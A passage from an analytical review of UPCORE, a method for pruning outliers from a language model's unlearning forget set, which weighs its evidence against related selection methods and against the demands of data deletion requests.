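UPCORE preserved model utility better than it preserved ROUGE scores. Unlearning the complete set lowered model utility from 0.433 to 0.182, while unlearning with UPCORE lowered it only to 0.350, avoiding about two-thirds of the loss. For ROUGE scores, UPCORE avoided only 30% of the loss on the retain set, 19% on world facts, 11% on real authors and 7% on neighbourhood questions.

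The harmonic mean could account for this mismatch. If model utility is the nine-part TOFU score, it can rise from 0.182 to 0.350 when just one of the nine numbers climbs from 0.035 to 0.207 and the other eight stay the same. The reported score also averages the six topics, so a large improvement on one or two of them could account for much of the difference. Patil and colleagues don't break the score down by component or topic. *TULIP* describes a weakness in this metric, so the ROUGE scores are a safer guide to how much knowledge UPCORE preserved.

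Most of the damage from unlearning appears to remain even with UPCORE. The neighbourhood score, which measures performance on related questions, fell from 0.820 to 0.190, a loss of more than three-quarters. This fits Dolgova and Stich's finding that unlearning does most harm close to the forget set. UPCORE removes outlying facts from the forget set, but unlearning the remaining facts can still damage what the model knows about related ones.

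Patil and colleagues write that UPCORE had the highest ROUGE scores on all the data that the model should keep. But for real authors, the random subset scored higher, at 0.724 against UPCORE's 0.706. The model also forgot slightly more with the random subset, with a forget score of 0.011 against 0.017 with UPCORE. Both gaps are small and could easily be due to chance. UPCORE's clearest ROUGE advantage over the random subset is on neighbourhood questions, where it scored 0.190 against 0.104.

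Patil and colleagues state that the untouched model scores 1.0 on each Counterfact topic, but its score on the retain set, which is one of those topics, is 0.546. They do not explain the discrepancy.

### Does lower variance explain the gains?

UPCORE lowers hidden state variance (HSV), but that may not be why it works. If lower variance produces the better trade-off, lowering it further should improve the trade-off further, at least up to a point.

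Patil and colleagues tested this by removing 10% to 50% of the forget set in steps of 10 percentage points. HSV fell steadily, but the AUC rose most between no removal and 10%, dipped at 20%, and was roughly stable from 30% onwards. They attribute the plateau to two opposing effects. Removing more questions preserves more of the model's other knowledge but weakens forgetting, because the algorithm trains on fewer of the facts the model should lose.

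This explanation is reasonable, since the AUC combines both effects, but it doesn't account for the dip at 20%, and the AUC alone can't confirm it. A clearer test would compare how much other knowledge is retained in runs that have forgotten equally much. It would also include a random subset at each size, to show whether choosing outliers still helps when half the questions are gone.

None of the correlations between HSV and AUC is statistically significant, and they also weren't strongest where UPCORE helped most. Under gradient ascent, UPCORE's largest gain over unlearning the complete set was on world facts, the score with the weakest correlation. The gains are similar enough that this could be chance, but the pattern adds no support for the variance explanation.

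The hardest result to reconcile with that account comes from two other outlier detectors. Local Outlier Factor compares the density of points around a given point with the density around its neighbours. One-Class SVM learns a boundary around the bulk of the data and treats whatever falls outside as an outlier. Patil and colleagues used each in place of Isolation Forest, with these AUC scores:

| Selection | Neighbourhood | Retain set | World facts | Real authors | Model utility |
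|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.568 | 0.488 | 0.720 | 0.891 | 0.343 |
| Random | 0.558 | 0.495 | 0.731 | 0.907 | 0.353 |
| One-Class SVM | 0.552 | 0.503 | 0.714 | 0.900 | 0.358 |
| Local Outlier Factor | 0.553 | 0.510 | 0.730 | 0.919 | 0.366 |
| Isolation Forest (UPCORE) | 0.608 | 0.523 | 0.769 | 0.933 | 0.387 |

Local Outlier Factor and One-Class SVM were not much better than removing questions at random. Local Outlier Factor beat the random subset on three scores, by at most 0.015, and One-Class SVM beat it on two, by at most 0.008. Both did worse than the complete set on neighbourhood questions, although Patil and colleagues write that other detectors also improve on the complete set. They conclude that Isolation Forest is better at telling outliers from normal data.

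That may be right, but Patil and colleagues don't report the HSV of the sets that the other detectors left behind. Local Outlier Factor might lower it only a little, because it can count a point far from the mean as normal if the region around it is about as sparse as the regions around its neighbours. One-Class SVM is harder to explain this way, because it removes points outside a boundary around the bulk of the data, and those points should contribute a lot to the variance. If it lowered HSV about as much as Isolation Forest did, variance can't explain why only one of them helped. Removing the 10% of points furthest from the mean would be a more direct test, but they report no such run.

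Later work suggests a possible link between variance and damage. *RepSelect* (2026) examines the directions in which a model's internal vectors for the forget set vary most. Existing unlearning methods concentrate their changes on these directions, but the retain set varies along them too. In a Llama model, the 50 strongest directions accounted for 36.4% of the retain set's variance, so changing how the model handles them also disturbs knowledge it should keep. Outlying points contribute heavily to such directions, and removing those points before unlearning might reduce the changes along directions the two sets share.

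UPCORE's experiments didn't measure this, and *RepSelect* draws a different practical conclusion from it. *RepSelect* suppresses the high-variance directions and updates only the others, so it doesn't need to leave any facts out of the forget set.

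## Whether the removed points are forgotten, and how far the evidence reaches

UPCORE leaves about a tenth of the unwanted facts out of unlearning, so it works as intended only if the model forgets those facts too. Patil and colleagues checked this by putting the pruned Counterfact questions to the unlearned model. They ran the same check on the questions that the random baseline left out. The ROUGE score was 1.00 beforehand, and after unlearning it is roughly the share of pruned facts that the model can still state. With about 40 pruned questions in each of six topics, the scores correspond to these approximate numbers of surviving facts:

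| Algorithm | UPCORE: score on pruned points | UPCORE: facts surviving out of 240 | Random: score on pruned points | Random: facts surviving out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.053 | 13 | 0.022 | 5 |
| Refusal | 0.127 | 30 | 0.169 | 41 |
| NPO | 0.231 | 55 | 0.206 | 49 |

The model lost most of the pruned facts, even though the unlearning algorithm never trained on them. This positive transfer also occurs with random pruning. UPCORE prunes facts that are unlike the rest, so they might be expected to survive more often than randomly pruned ones. They did under gradient ascent and NPO, but not under refusal training. The gaps are only 6 to 11 facts and, without repeated runs, could be due to chance.

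A more useful comparison would be the score on the same facts after unlearning the complete forget set. For gradient ascent it was probably close to 0.018, the score for the complete set, so leaving the outliers out probably reduced forgetting only slightly. Patil and colleagues give no such score for refusal training or NPO. Forgetting is slow with NPO, and many of the 55 facts that survived might have done so even if the algorithm had trained on them.

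Patil and colleagues attribute the transfer to over-generalisation within a topic. The facts in a Counterfact topic share a few question forms and a small pool of answers. An update that makes "Japan" less likely after one question about a university's location will probably make it less likely after another. The same over-generalisation causes the collateral damage. UPCORE therefore depends on imprecise unlearning. An algorithm that erased only the facts it trained on would cause no collateral damage but would also leave every pruned fact intact.

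### How little of the forget set is enough

Forgetting can spread from far smaller subsets than UPCORE's. In *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, Pal, Wang and colleagues tested NPO and RMU (representation misdirection unlearning) on two benchmarks, WMDP (hazardous knowledge in biology and cybersecurity) and MUSE (the Harry Potter books and news articles). RMU pushes the model's internal vectors for unwanted text towards random ones. Training on a random 5% of the forget set caused about as much forgetting as training on all of it, provided that training went on for longer. With 1%, RMU needed more than 70 passes through the data instead of the usual one. Seventy passes through 1% of the set still process fewer examples than one pass through all of it, so a small subset needs more repetition but not necessarily more computation.

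They also compared random choice with three selection rules. One rule, the most similar to UPCORE's, groups the examples by the model's internal representations of them and ranks them by distance from the centre of their group. The table shows the WMDP results with 5% of the forget set. Forgetting is 100 minus the model's percentage accuracy on four-option questions about the hazardous material, so a model that guesses scores about 75. Utility is accuracy on MMLU. The results for random choice are means over five trials, with standard deviations.

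| Algorithm and topic | Forgetting: full set | Forgetting: random 5% | Forgetting: distance-based 5% | Utility: full set | Utility: random 5% | Utility: distance-based 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, biology | 69.5 | 72.0 ± 1.8 | 73.8 | 57.5 | 56.7 ± 0.4 | 56.9 |
| NPO, biology | 74.1 | 72.5 ± 1.2 | 71.7 | 52.2 | 54.1 ± 0.6 | 56.2 |
| RMU, cybersecurity | 73.6 | 73.3 ± 0.8 | 73.6 | 57.9 | 57.9 ± 0.1 | 57.5 |
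| NPO, cybersecurity | 68.2 | 67.2 ± 4.2 | 67.5 | 56.8 | 57.2 ± 0.4 | 55.7 |

Choosing points by distance from the centre made no clear difference to forgetting. On utility, it was clearly better than random choice in one case, clearly worse in two and about equal in the fourth. In the case where it helped, NPO on biology, the other two rules also beat random choice, by 1.6 and 2.4 points. Those rules rank examples by gradient size and by how well the model has memorised them, so distance from the centre may not be the reason for the gain.

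These results don't support selection by distance, but they don't rule out a benefit from UPCORE. Pal and colleagues removed 90% to 99% of the forget set, whereas UPCORE's main experiments remove 10%. Pal and colleagues also measured utility on MMLU, a set of general exam questions that mostly have little to do with the forget set. UPCORE's clearest ROUGE advantage over a random subset was on neighbourhood questions, and that kind of benefit might not show up on MMLU.

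To explain why so little data is enough, Pal and colleagues asked another language model to pick out the words in each subset most closely tied to the hazardous topic. They then unlearned only those words, kept in their original order. After 300 passes, this produced most of the forgetting. They suspect that a few high-impact words drive unlearning and that the examples in current benchmarks largely repeat one another. They think the effect might shrink considerably if the examples were independent. Counterfact topics are similarly repetitive, so forgetting may spread less to the points UPCORE prunes when a forget set is more mixed.

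Unlearning from a small subset can also be less durable. Pal and colleagues fine-tuned models unlearned with NPO on up to 600 maths problems or news items, which were not chosen to teach the hazardous material. All the models regained some of the lost knowledge. In some cases, such as the biology models trained on maths problems, they regained more of it, and faster, when the forget set had been small. Pal and colleagues suggest that this happens because the new training data can outweigh a small forget set. That should matter less for UPCORE's core forget set, which is nearly as large as the original. The pruned facts might return more easily because no unlearning step targeted them directly, but Patil and colleagues did not test this with fine-tuning. Unlearning from a small subset held up about as well as unlearning from the full set against an automated search for prompts that bring out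 forgotten knowledge. The search lowered the forgetting score by 20.7 points when 5% of the data had been used and by 21.8 points when all of it had.

### What this means for deletion requests

Suppose 400 people ask a company to make its model forget a fact about them. UPCORE would leave out 40 of those facts, and the model would forget them only if the effect of unlearning the other 360 carried over. In the Counterfact experiments, about 1 pruned fact in 19 survived gradient ascent, 1 in 8 survived refusal training and nearly 1 in 4 survived NPO. A low average score doesn't help someone whose own record survives. The risk is also uneven, because UPCORE always leaves out the records least like the others.

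A developer could reduce the risk by testing every pruned record after unlearning, then running further unlearning on those the model can still produce. The test would take one question per record. But the extra training would use only outliers, which UPCORE removes because they are supposed to do the most damage to the model's other knowledge. Patil and colleagues did not try this.

Even if a pruned record passes such a test, the model may still recall it when the question is worded differently. In *Forgetting Similar Samples*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on question-answer pairs and 50 paraphrases of each target pair, then used eight methods to unlearn only the target pairs. With one exception, the models still answered the paraphrased questions better than they had before learning the material. The paraphrases in the training data also made the target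 pairs themselves harder to forget.

This transfer is much weaker than in the UPCORE experiments, but the task was also harder. Forgetting had to spread from one example to 50 others, whereas UPCORE trains on about 360 facts and needs forgetting to spread to 40 more. The study is more relevant to testing, because Patil and colleagues' results on reworded prompts cover the whole forget set and so don't show whether the pruned facts in particular stay hidden when someone rephrases the question.

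Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, distinguish between removing data from a model and suppressing it in the model's outputs. Removal, in their sense, means exact unlearning or an approximation with a proven guarantee. Suppression only makes unwanted output less likely. All three algorithms in the UPCORE experiments are suppression methods.

If a law required removal, UPCORE would probably not satisfy it for any record, including the ones it trains on. Bogen and colleagues note that people still disagree about how the GDPR's right to deletion applies to trained models. Where suppression is enough, they expect that policymakers will have to judge whether a developer has made reasonable efforts, because no technique will suppress everything. By that standard, a developer who deliberately left someone's record out of the procedure could find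 the choice hard to defend, unless they had checked that the model forgot the record anyway. The problem is smaller when the aim is to weaken a model's knowledge of a whole subject and no individual has a claim to any one record.

### Other rules for choosing what to unlearn

UPCORE looks only at the unwanted data, not at the data to keep. Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo (2025), in *Distributional Unlearning*, use both kinds of data. They treat the unwanted data and the data to keep as two probability distributions, $p_1$ and $p_2$, and look for a small set of deletions that leaves a distribution $p$ with

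$$\mathrm{KL}(p_1 \parallel p) \geq \alpha, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p_2 \parallel p) \leq \varepsilon.$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how poorly $p$ describes data from the other distribution. The edited data should therefore describe the unwanted material badly and the rest well. The basic method deletes the unwanted examples furthest from the average of the data to keep, then retrains the model.

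On three real datasets, a variant of this rule worked better. It also favours examples close to the average of the unwanted data, which resembles UPCORE's preference for typical points. On a set of small photographs, halving a classifier's accuracy on cats required deleting 50% of the cat images with this variant, compared with 80% at random. The ICLR 2026 conference version, *Distributional Machine Unlearning via Selective Data Removal*, reports strong forgetting with 15% to 82% fewer deletions than removing all the unwanted data. These experiments retrained small classifiers, so they show which examples most influence training, but not which ones do the most damage when an algorithm such as gradient ascent unlearns them from a language model.

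A method for image classifiers uses nearly the reverse of UPCORE's rule. In *PeriUn*, Yoo, Han and colleagues unlearn only the images that the model classifies with the least confidence. These tend to lie at the edge of their class in the model's internal space, so they resemble the points that UPCORE drops. They reason that a model retrained without the forget set still recognises a typical picture of a cat, because it has seen many others, but mostly gets the unusual pictures wrong. Unlearning the typical pictures therefore takes the model further from the retrained one.

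The gains depended heavily on the algorithm. Yoo and colleagues scored closeness to the retrained model on a scale up to 100. With a method that assigns random labels to the forget set, unlearning only half the images raised the score from 74.0 to 96.1 in the most favourable case. With gradient ascent, the score never changed by more than 0.2 points. *PeriUn* doesn't directly contradict UPCORE, because its goal is to imitate retraining, while Patil and colleagues want the model to stop giving any of the answers in the forget set. But it shows that edge points can be the most useful ones to unlearn under a different goal and algorithm.

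GRACE, the gradient-based selector from Bushipaka and colleagues, chooses a retain set as well as a forget set. It subtracts the part of each candidate's gradient that points in the direction of forgetting, then groups the candidates by what is left and takes representative examples from each group. Under any one unlearning algorithm, GRACE and two other selectors differed by at most 0.012 in forgetting, on a scale from 0 to 1. Utility varied much more. With gradient difference on a Llama model, it ranged from 0.21 to 0.46, and GRACE scored highest.

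That pattern fits UPCORE's premise that the choice of data affects damage more than it affects forgetting. But part of GRACE's benefit comes from the retain set, which UPCORE leaves unchanged. When Bushipaka and colleagues kept GRACE's retain set and swapped in a competing method's forget set, utility fell from 0.57 to 0.55 on one dataset and from 0.48 to 0.45 on the other. GRACE's forget set helped a little in that test, and developers may gain more by choosing the retain set well.

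Some researchers add facts to the forget set instead of removing them. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, point out that a model can infer a forgotten fact from related ones. For example, a model that no longer recalls that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings can still infer it if it recalls that Arthur Weasley is the father of both. Their method, DUMIC, searches the model for such chains of facts. It then picks a set of supporting facts that breaks every chain it has found, minimizing a total in which facts the model is more confident of count for more. The developer unlearns these facts along with the original targets.

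Wang and colleagues measured how far unlearning weakened the chains, with 1 as the best score. With NPO on Qwen3.5-27B, the score rose from 0.794 when unlearning the targets alone to 0.926 with DUMIC. Some gain is expected because DUMIC trains directly on facts in such chains. DUMIC also reduced nearby knowledge, as the share of related questions on which the model kept its original answer fell from 0.889 to 0.777. Nearby knowledge fell under all five algorithms on Qwen. On Gemma4-31B, it fell under two and rose slightly under the other three.

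DUMIC shows a risk in leaving facts out of the forget set. If the model still knows a pruned fact, it could use that fact to reconstruct another that it appears to have forgotten. Patil and colleagues tested direct questions, rephrasings and role-play prompts, but not inference from related facts.

### Conditions that remain untested

Patil and colleagues' paper has no limitations section, but it tested only one model, Llama-3.1-8B, with small LoRA edits to one layer. Both choices could matter, because the loss of nearby knowledge under DUMIC differed between Qwen and Gemma, and its results also changed with the type of edit. When Wang and colleagues unlearned only the target facts in Qwen with gradient ascent, the score for weakening chains was 0.799 when they trained all the weights and 0.109 when they used LoRA.

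The type of edit could affect positive transfer in particular. A rank-1 edit has only one direction, so it has little room to treat facts separately. An edit with more freedom might erase the core facts more selectively and leave more of the pruned ones intact. The UPCORE results are compatible with this, since more pruned facts survived under refusal training and NPO, which used rank 4. But the algorithms also differed, so the comparison can't separate the effect of rank from that of the algorithm.

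The forget sets consisted of short factual questions, and even the longer TriviaQA answers are mostly names and titles. Many practical unlearning requests concern longer texts, such as biographies or passages from books. UPCORE takes each point's internal vector from the end of a question, so a developer working with documents would have to choose another position. It is unknown whether outliers chosen that way would still be the right points to remove.

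Each forget set also covered a single topic, and each run started from the original model. Deletion requests from unrelated people would be much more varied and would arrive over months or years. UPCORE would still prune a fixed share of each batch, but the remaining records might have too little in common with the pruned ones for forgetting to spread to them. Repeated unlearning could also damage the model more than a single run does.

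Bushipaka and colleagues and Pal and colleagues both discuss UPCORE, but neither group ran it. GRACE would be a natural method to compare with UPCORE directly, because Bushipaka and colleagues also used a version of Llama-3.1-8B. The test would give both selectors the same facts and the same retain set, to isolate the effect of the choice of forget data. It would compare the damage to nearby knowledge at equal levels of forgetting, and separately count how many of the omitted facts remain in the model.
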